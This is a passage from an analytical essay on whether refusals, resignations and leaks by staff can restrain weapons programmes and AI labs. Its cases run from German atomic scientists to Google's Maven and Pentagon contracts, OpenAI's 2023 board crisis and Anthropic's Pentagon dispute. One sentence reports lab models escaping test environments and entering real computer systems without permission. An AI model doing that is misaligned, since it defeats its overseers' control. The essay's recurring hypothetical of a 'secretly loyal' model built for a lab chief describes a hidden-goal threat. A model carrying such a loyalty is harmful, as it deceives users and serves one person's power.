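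German scientists did not stop their country's atomic bomb effort by refusing to work on it. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, describes a 150-page report, probably by the army physicist Kurt Diebner and younger scientists on the project, that strongly recommended an industrial effort. Army officials rejected the recommendation in the winter of 1941–42 because the war was going worse than expected and they needed the resources elsewhere. Heisenberg attributed the decision to a later meeting, in June 1942, in which he had played a large part. Walker finds no documentary evidence that the scientists deliberately obstructed the work, and he thinks it implausible. They believed that nobody could finish a bomb before the war ended, so they had no reason to prevent one.

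In July 1945 the Allies brought ten German scientists to Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall* covers their reaction to Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, suggested that the physicists hadn't built a bomb because they "didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, who had helped to discover nuclear fission, didn't believe this but was thankful that they had failed. Erich Bagge, another of the ten, later called the claim absurd, at least as a description of the whole group. Heisenberg admitted he was glad that they had worked on a reactor rather than a bomb. He also said they wouldn't have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

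Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) warns against treating any of these remarks as decisive. The British transcribed only what interested them, and most of the transcript survives only in translation from the German. The speakers also contradicted each other and themselves. Robert Jungk, whose popular 1956 book spread the story of principled refusal, later called it wishful thinking.

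Some of the German scientists were probably reluctant, but none seems to have had to refuse anything. In an interview on the Stadt Haigerloch website, Heisenberg recalls that in the summer of 1942 they hesitated to ask for much money. His reluctance may have been sincere, but the army had already made its decision.

### Why refusal had so little effect

In each case many scientists thought that a rival might develop the weapon first, and this belief mattered even when there was no real rival. German officials gave up on an industrial effort in the winter of 1941–42, but Rotblat heard that there was no German bomb project only in the autumn of 1944. For more than two and a half years, the Allies were competing with an opponent that had largely given up. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on the bomb without the German threat. When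 that threat disappeared, the Soviet Union took its place.

An AI lab's chief could not easily cite competition with a rival as the reason to build a model that secretly favours the chief's own businesses. But the chief could describe the work as a defence against a competitor's secretly loyal model, and some engineers would believe it.

Replacements were also easy to find, as the many proposals sent to the SDI office show. Germany lost many excellent physicists, and Heisenberg thought this was one reason America had better prospects of building a bomb. But most of those physicists had fled persecution, and some then helped to build the American bomb.

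Secrecy kept objections from reaching people who might have acted on them. The authorities silenced Rotblat and, according to Nuclear Secrecy, had eight changes made to the Franck Report before its publication in 1946. The advice against the hydrogen bomb stayed classified for decades. SDI's critics could argue in public, and they appear to have had the most influence of these groups while the project was under way.

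The objections of 1945 also came late, when the government had spent about $2 billion and had a bomb ready. Some scientists at Los Alamos had wanted to see the test before joining a debate about using the weapon. Earlier objections would have had a better chance, although the hydrogen bomb committee objected early enough and still lost.

These are all famous weapons projects, which makes refusal look less effective than it is. If a government drops an idea because its scientists would never agree to it, there may be no project for historians to study. West Germany may be an example. In 1957, 18 of its leading scientists issued a public declaration refusing to take part in any work on nuclear weapons. The signers included Heisenberg, Hahn and Weizsäcker, and they lived in a democracy at peace. Science for the People claims that their refusal ended a government bomb project. That is too strong,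 since West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make such weapons on its territory, but the declaration made it harder to go back on the promise.

### Slower effects

Rotblat spent the rest of his career on medical physics and on campaigning against nuclear weapons. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss disarmament. In 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The citation, quoted in Holdren's *Retrospective*, honours their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms" without quite crediting them with success.

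Admirers of Pugwash often give it some credit for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. George Brown, a congressman, said wider protests by American scientists helped bring about both. It is hard to say how much Pugwash or the protests mattered, because parents were also frightened of radioactive fallout, and the American and Soviet governments wanted to save money and avoid a nuclear war. Still, scientists supplied arguments and technical ideas that politicians could use. The 1963 treaty relied on each side detecting the other's tests from a distance, much as Fermi and Rabi had proposed for the hydrogen bomb 14 years earlier.

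Refusal could also spread to other fields. In September 1987, campaigners inspired by the SDI boycott started a similar pledge against research on biological and chemical weapons, and several hundred scientists signed within two months. Such a pledge might make the next generation of researchers less willing to do this work, even if it doesn't stop any current project.

The test ban came in 1963, almost 19 years after Rotblat left Los Alamos. It was still useful then because there were still nuclear weapons to limit. But a lab chief who needed a secretly loyal AI model for a single election or takeover would have finished using it long before 19 years had passed.

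## What have protests and resignations changed at AI labs?

Staff at AI companies have mostly protested about publicly known projects, especially military contracts, and have won at least once. They have some advantages over the weapons physicists. Rival companies want to hire them, they can often read about their employer's deals in the press, and several of their protests began before anyone had signed a contract.

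### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. When its employees found out in early 2018, thousands signed a petition against the work and several resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which lapsed the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons mainly intended to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

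Staff pressure very probably caused Google to leave the project. Google had shown no sign of wanting to leave before the protest, and Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, says the petition and resignations eventually forced it out. Later in 2018, Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with the principles.

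But Maven was a small contract for Google, so the company lost little revenue by giving it up. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct. It worked by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth, which is much easier when a project isn't worth much. The Pentagon also carried on with Maven, using other contractors such as Palantir, so although the protest changed what Google did, it probably had little effect on the military's capabilities.

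Google removed both prohibitions from its principles on 4 February 2025, after they had been in place for six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited a global competition for AI leadership, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By December 2025, the Pentagon had a platform for all defence personnel that ran on Google's Gemini chatbot.

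The company had written the principles itself and could delete them without anyone else's agreement. By 2025 its staff were also less able to oppose it. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and heavy spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018.

### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

The most powerful threat by staff to leave an AI lab came at OpenAI in 2023, and it did not concern weapons. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time, and its duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but it gave the staff no examples.

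Within three days of Sam Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

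The staff's threat to leave met all the conditions Hirschman thought exit needed. It was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs and had the computing power they needed to continue their work. The board would have lost almost all of the company's staff, and because they acted together, it had no time to replace them.

Signing the letter took little courage once most colleagues had signed, and by the end refusing may have taken more. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may still have been sincere. The board had dismissed a popular leader without a proper explanation, and even people who cared only about the mission could have thought the board was wrecking the company.

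Whether the board was right to dismiss Altman is still disputed. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. Either way, the staff's threat defeated the body that had the power to restrain the chief executive.

So mass exit can protect a leader as well as restrain one. In the example of the secretly loyal model, suppose that one of the four engineers told the board about the plan. If the board dismissed the chief, hundreds of people who had seen none of the evidence might walk out. A board that remembered November 2023 might therefore decide against the dismissal.

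### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies to drop their restrictions on how it could use their models. Anthropic had a $200 million contract to supply its Claude models for classified work. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's timeline of the dispute. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed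 from its systems within 180 days.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) describes the Pentagon's sanction against Anthropic as the use of a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic, and Hegseth tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with it.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, and the results conflict. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The same judge blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, so the Pentagon can still exclude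 Claude from its own work. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Anthropic's executives decided to refuse, and there is no public evidence that their staff forced them to. They may have found it easier because they expected most of their staff to approve, but that would be hard to prove. The case is better evidence of what refusal costs a company than of staff influence. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even so, by September it was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

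The Pentagon still had other AI suppliers after the refusal. On 1 May it named eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Star Wars missile defense program had survived a boycott in the same way.

### OpenAI and Google sign

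OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It claimed the contract protected the same two limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording, as Turner points out in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. After a few days of public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language about surveillance of Americans.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned on 7 March. She thought the company had rushed into the announcement without defining the safeguards. Her resignation got a lot of attention, but it can't have caused the new wording, which OpenAI had announced several days earlier. Criticism from users and staff probably contributed to that change in the deal's terms, but the deal still went ahead.

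Google took two months longer, which gave its staff time to organise. Alex Turner, the safety researcher who left DeepMind in June, describes the campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. At the end of February, Turner posted a message in one of DeepMind's internal discussion channels calling for Google to support Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues marked it with a heart. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising directly in such channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, he and some friends collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

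In April more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified AI work. Google signed the contract within days. Senior managers had repeatedly told Turner that the company would never agree to such terms, and he learned of the signing from a group chat. If other employees believed similar assurances, they had less reason to protest while Google could still have refused.

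The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Turner considers the restrictions weaker than OpenAI's, because "should not" isn't binding.

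A week later some of DeepMind's British staff tried to form a union. They wanted Google to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Their union reported 98% support for the bid in a vote of its own members at DeepMind. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people. Google answered that there had been no vote among employees generally and that it valued constructive dialogue. The campaign also planned research strikes, in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. Strikers put pressure on a company without leaving it, so strikes avoid the selection effect that makes resignation risky.

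Employees resigned one at a time over the following months. Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Google's Android, announced his departure the same month. He described himself as a pacifist who would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare, and complained that nobody inside the company was debating the deal, according to Business Today (2026). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have little knowledge of the Pentagon's uses of its AI and no power to veto them.

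Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned later in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She began to have doubts when she learned of Project Nimbus, under which Google provides AI tools to Israel's military. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She wrote a farewell letter urging colleagues to "stay human".

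None of this has changed the contract so far. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. But Liguori said people at the company were afraid for their careers.

### Did the Pentagon remember Maven?

The best evidence that the 2018 protest had a lasting effect is a March 2026 *New York Times* report (quoted in Turner) that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the negotiations said the officials were reluctant because Google had dropped a military contract after employees protested. Some officials worried that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

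A recent legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits had added to their concern. Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI had signed it, and a former official said the Google signatures reminded people of the earlier protests. Turner had recruited Dean and 8 of the 18 DeepMind signers, so he thinks the campaign increased the Pentagon's hesitation.

A history of staff revolt may make an AI company a less attractive supplier to the military. The claim rests on a few anonymous sources, but it is plausible, because a military that builds a system around one company's model has good reason to care whether the company's engineers will still support it in three years. Staff can therefore have some influence even if they don't persuade their own leaders.

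The effect did not prevent the deal, which Google signed about six weeks after the report. It might even have worked against the staff, because a company that needs to prove its reliability to a nervous customer may offer weaker restrictions than its competitors. Google's restrictions do look weak, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

Google's withdrawal that February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones may be better news for the objectors. Google's entry had been successful, and it officially withdrew for lack of resources, but Bloomberg reviewed records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Turner gives the company credit for this. If such reviews regularly stop projects, a list of public protests will miss some of the staff's influence.

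### One indispensable executive

Turner did not expect the petitions to work by themselves. In January, he first planned to organise about ten people who were hard to replace to get Google to stop selling cloud services to US immigration authorities, but then he thought one such person might be enough.

Turner reasoned that if Dean told Pichai he would leave over the contract, Google might fear losing him more than it feared the government. Dean had been Google's 30th employee, had developed some of its most important algorithms and was co-leading Gemini. In 2018 he had also signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

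The plan deliberately relied on one person with enough leverage, Dean, rather than a large coalition of senior staff. Turner thought Pichai could break up a coalition by offering some members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that their own departure could achieve anything and would stay too. Turner did get several senior employees to indicate that they would support Dean if he acted, so that he wouldn't feel alone.

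He also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to demand. It required human control over each use of force and prohibited using AI to build profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. It allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. A review body of seven senior staff, two of them from Google's cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay each one by at most ten days. If Pichai overruled the body, all AI employees would learn of it in a yearly report.

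Turner and Dean had lunch in California on 17 March. Turner says only that Dean didn't take up the suggestion of heading the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic, but the senior staff still hadn't given a verdict when Google signed.

Outside allies did not help much either. At a conference in February, Turner asked Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, for a public statement. Russell agreed to try to organise one and to poll the members of an AI safety association. Turner says neither the statement nor the poll appeared, though Russell's account may differ.

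Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat would have won at least some binding terms. This assumes that one indispensable person could change the deal, which is what the plan was supposed to test. Dean might have made a threat that failed, or objected privately without making one. Google had strong reasons to sign regardless of what he did. It held many government contracts, the Justice Department was pursuing it over alleged monopolies, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

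### When and why Jeff Dean left

Dean did leave, but apparently not over the Pentagon deal, which was not among his stated reasons. Google announced his departure on 5 August 2026, more than three months after it signed the contract. After 27 years there, he was starting Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in the new company and provide its cloud computing. Dean told the *New York Times* that independence would allow decisions that were not in the company's "purist financial interests".

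Without further evidence, Jeff Dean's exit belongs with the ordinary job moves, though private misgivings about the contract could have contributed. People who leave in protest don't usually have their former employer as an investor, and Pichai said that Dean was leaving on good terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

The departure of Dean and his colleagues is mixed evidence about Turner's plan. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 4% of its market value on the day of the announcement, so investors seem to have cared about losing them, although the same news included Hassabis's move from chief executive to chairman. A threat from Dean in March might have got Pichai's attention. But Google released a much stronger Gemini model eight weeks after the announcement, and if Pichai had expected that, he could have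 let Dean leave.

### Jacob Coxon and the calls to slow down

Some staff object to the speed of AI development rather than to any one contract. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning because Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

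Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He was warning about a danger that Anthropic openly acknowledged rather than exposing something it had hidden.

Two senior colleagues then agreed with him in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superhuman systems. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thinks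 this public agreement set the case apart from earlier resignations. The case is a very small-scale example of exit encouraging voice, as in East Germany.

In late July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

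The signers might have welcomed several things that happened afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training or testing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep advancing at maximum speed for much longer. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him.

The order of events doesn't support crediting the staff with all of this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* shows that Pachocki published his warning on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. The pauses also came before the resignation, though Nolan links them partly to the growing concern that had produced the July letter. But both companies had discovered over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. That alone would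 be a good reason to pause, and it also frightened many of the people who signed the letter, so the incidents may explain both the protest and the response.

The pauses were also limited. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. On the day Coxon resigned, the company announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem.

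Staff and executives were asking for much the same thing, mostly from the government, so we can learn little from the episode about whether staff can make a lab act against its leaders' wishes. In the government's first answer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws under which a lab might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

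Some critics doubt that the executives mean it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of publicly favouring rules while their lobbyists fought them, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against compulsory outside audits in several states. Even so, the bosses may find it harder to drop the subject later because more than 1,000 employees have said the same thing. That would be useful, but it is too early to tell whether it will happen.

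### What made the difference?

| Case | What staff wanted | Pressure | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | An end to work on drone footage | Petition by thousands, several resignations | Contract lapsed; Google ruled out AI for weapons | Nearly seven years |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Altman's return | Over 90% of staff threatened to leave | Altman returned; three directors lost their seats | Altman still leads OpenAI |
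| OpenAI, Pentagon deal, 2026 | Firmer limits on use | Public and internal criticism, then Kalinowski's resignation | Clearer wording on surveillance, before she resigned | Under a year so far |
| Google, Pentagon deal, 2026 | No deal, or binding limits | Petition, letter, union bid, several resignations | Google signed without binding limits | No concession |
| Several labs, pace of AI, 2026 | Government support for ways to slow down | Letter by over 1,300, Coxon's resignation | Partial pauses and similar calls by executives, with unclear causes | Too early to tell |

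The clearest difference between OpenAI in 2023 and Google in 2026 is the share of its staff each stood to lose. OpenAI's board faced losing nearly everyone. The 600 people who signed the Google letter were well under 1% of the company's employees, and signing did not commit them to leave. Google could reasonably expect almost all of them to be at work the next week, and those who did resign left over a period of five months.

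Timing also affected how much leverage staff had. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board changed its mind, so the board could still keep them by giving in. Most of the Google resignations came after the contract was signed. By then, most of those employees had already decided to go, and Google would have had to break an agreement with the US government to win them back. A resignation at that stage can warn the public or ease the employee's conscience, but it gives the company very little reason to negotiate.

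Maven is harder to explain this way, because Google gave in even though only a few people resigned. Google probably gave in because it had little to lose. In 2018 the government had not just blacklisted a rival for refusing similar work. By 2026 a refusal could have endangered far more than one contract, and other companies had already agreed to the terms. The same staff pressure would probably have achieved less in 2026 even if the labour market for engineers had been as good as it was in 2018.

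This makes it risky to rely on Maven as a precedent. Staff can probably stop a marginal project that their leaders don't care much about, but a chief executive who wants a model with a secret loyalty presumably cares about it a lot.

### Should staff decide how armies use AI?

The Pentagon had serious reasons for refusing to let suppliers set conditions. Hegseth argued that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, and the appeals court's majority took the danger seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic denied endangering anyone and argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would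 violate fundamental rights.

Democratic accountability is another argument for the government's position. American voters choose the president and Congress, and can remove them if they dislike what the armed forces do. Nobody elected DeepMind's engineers, many of whom work in London. If a few hundred people with rare skills could veto any lawful military use of AI, they would have much more say over defence policy than other citizens. People who approve when engineers refuse to help with surveillance might feel differently if the same engineers refused to help a country defend itself against missiles.

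Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in an interview that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He thought Google needed to work with governments, while weighing the benefits of each use against the harms. A lab that supplies the military may also keep some influence over how the military uses AI. Turner replies that this influence can't be worth much, because it didn't produce a single binding term in Google's contract.

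But a company that declines to sell something isn't commanding an army, and elected officials kept their power to decide because the Pentagon found other suppliers. "Lawful" may also be a weak standard, because legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could turn scattered records into a profile of each citizen. Turner's proposal would have let Google retire its own standards once Congress had passed substantial laws on the same uses, which reasonably answers the worry about unelected engineers. The government also doesn't always obey the law. The judge in San Francisco found that it had acted illegally in punishing Anthropic.

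These disagreements make military contracts a hard test of whether staff can limit misuse. Many thoughtful people at Google presumably supported the Pentagon deal or didn't mind it, so the lack of a revolt doesn't show that they would tolerate every kind of misuse. Hardly anyone would defend a model that secretly served the chief executive's private interests. If 90% of a lab's staff threatened to leave over such a model, the chief executive would probably have to give in.

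Staff can protest or resign over a project only if they know about it. Google's managers didn't tell their staff when they signed the Pentagon contract, but reporters had been following the negotiations for months, and the news came out almost at once. If a lab's chief hid a project, no customer would announce it and no reporters would be waiting for the news.

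## How likely is someone to expose a hidden project?

When a lab's chief hides a project, outsiders usually have to wait until somebody who knows about it talks. This becomes more likely as more people know and as time passes. Suppose that N people know, and that each of them has the same probability p of exposing the project in any given year, whatever the others do. One person stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − p. All N people stay quiet for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt), so the chance that at least one of them exposes the project is:

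1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If p is 1%, five people have about a 5% chance of exposing the project within a year. The chance is about 63% for a hundred people and nearly 100% for a thousand. The chief's four engineers in the secret-loyalty example would have a 4% chance in the first year and an 18% chance over five years. A resignation wouldn't lower the chance, because the engineer who left would still know about the project. The formula doesn't help with a lone insider, because the only person counted in N is the culprit.

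On these assumptions, a project that needs hundreds of informed people can't stay secret for long, but a project with a team of four will probably stay secret.

### When people keep quiet together

Real people don't decide independently. A chief can compartmentalize a project so that a hundred people work on it but only three are told what it is for. N is then three, and the chance of exposure within a year falls from 63% to 3%. The other 97 might still work out the truth, but probably by sharing what they know, so whether one of them finds out depends on what the others have seen and are willing to discuss.

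The longer people work on a hidden project, the less likely they are to report it, because they come to share the guilt. An engineer who learns the project's real purpose on the first day can report it without admitting any wrongdoing. After a year of preparing the training data, the same engineer would have to confess to taking part and incriminate the rest of the team. Fear also affects everyone at once. If the lab's chief sues one former employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement, all the others hear about it and become more cautious.

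Shared reasons for silence matter most in large groups. Suppose that in half of all hidden projects each person has a 2% yearly chance of speaking up, and in the other half guilt or fear keeps everyone silent. The average chance per person is 1%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred people exposes the project within a year is 43%, compared with 63% if everyone had an independent 1% chance. With a thousand people it is 50%, and adding more people or years can't raise it further.

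### Estimating p from secrets that came out

The 1% is made up. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (David Robert Grimes, 2016) tried to estimate the real figure from three secrets that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for spying on internet users, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin after doctors knew it cured the disease. The third was bad forensic science at the FBI, which helped convict innocent people.

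Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. He then used the number of people and years involved to estimate p, the chance that any one person would expose the secret in a given year. For PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, p is about 0.0004%. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives 0.0245%, about 60 times as high.

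Grimes wanted to rebut conspiracy theories, such as the idea that NASA faked the Moon landings, so he used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators. He concluded that secrets shared by 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. This fits poorly with his own calculation that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure. His conclusion is much more convincing for the 411,000 people he assigned to the Moon hoax.

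Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of the curves were impossible. In those curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as conspirators died, but a secret can't become secret again. Grimes had applied a formula for a constant number of conspirators to a shrinking number. He fixed this in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), and his main conclusions still held because they assumed a constant number.

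Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody can get a general value of p from three cases that disagree so widely. No correction could fix this problem. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Grimes added no estimates when he returned to the subject in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), and he again used the lowest of the three.

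In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen adds that Grimes counted only secrets that had come out. Nobody knows how many others are still hidden, and leaving them out makes p too high. Grimes also counted whole organisations rather than just the people who knew, which makes p too low. Most of the NSA's 30,000 staff presumably didn't know what PRISM was doing. Grimes acknowledges both problems, but thinks his other assumptions were cautious enough to make up for the first.

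The second problem can change the answer a lot. Grimes mentions that 28 FBI agents did the microscopic hair analysis at the centre of the forensic scandal. Using 28 people instead of 500 raises p from 0.0245% to about 0.44%. The table shows the chance of exposure within one year for each value of p, using the simple formula.

| Yearly chance for each person | Five people know | 100 people know | 1,000 people know |
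|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM, all NSA staff) | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 0.0245% (FBI, all forensic staff) | 0.1% | 2.4% | 22% |
| 0.44% (FBI, hair analysts only) | 2.2% | 36% | 99% |
| 1% (made up) | 5% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

For a hundred people, the chance of exposure ranges from almost zero to better than even, so neither a lab's chief nor its critics can use the formula to judge how safe a medium-sized secret is. The column for five people is more useful because the chance is low in every row.

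Hagen also cites an objection by another philosopher, Dentith, that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Frederic Whitehurst reported colleagues at the FBI's laboratory, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. If that is typical, a secret loyalty is most likely to be exposed by someone who works near the chief's four engineers and stumbles on what they are doing. Even a chief who chooses those four can't choose everyone else who might come across their work.

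### How company frauds come to light

Fraud is a better-studied kind of secret, and economists have estimated how much of it stays hidden. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 following the scandal at its client Enron, its other clients faced much closer scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared those clients with other companies and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Their estimates ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on how they defined fraud.

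*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), an earlier paper by the same economists, covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, all of which had come to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the main financial regulator (7%). The media and the regulators of particular industries exposed 13% each. In 82% of the cases where an employee's name became public, the employee alleged that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many of these employees said they wouldn't expose a fraud again.

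Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Americans who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers, and such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between the industries. So p isn't fixed, and a society could probably raise it by paying people to report.

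More recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, in which members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) describe 2,402 cases they investigated from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they uncovered roughly a quarter of the frauds. The typical fraud lasted 12 months overall, 23 months when committed by an owner or executive, and eight when committed by an ordinary employee. Senior people can override checks and intimidate witnesses, and the chief of an AI lab could do the same.

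Frauds with one perpetrator, two, or three or more all lasted a median of 12 months. If each accomplice added an independent chance of exposure, the larger groups should have been caught sooner. They may have been better at hiding what they did, or the risk of exposure may have come mainly from colleagues who weren't involved. In either case, cutting the team from four to two would help the chief less than the formula implies.

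The ACFE cases include only frauds that somebody discovered and investigated, so the true median duration is probably longer. Fraud is also easier to notice than a secret loyalty, because money goes missing, accounts fail to balance, and customers, suppliers and other outsiders supply about a third of the tips. The legislator's aide who gets a slightly slanted summary of a bill suffers no measurable loss. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) argues that employees and contractors are likely to see many of the risks from advanced AI before auditors, regulators or the public can. If so, AI labs depend more than banks do on their staff to expose wrongdoing, because there are fewer other ways to discover it.

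### Thirty famous whistleblowers

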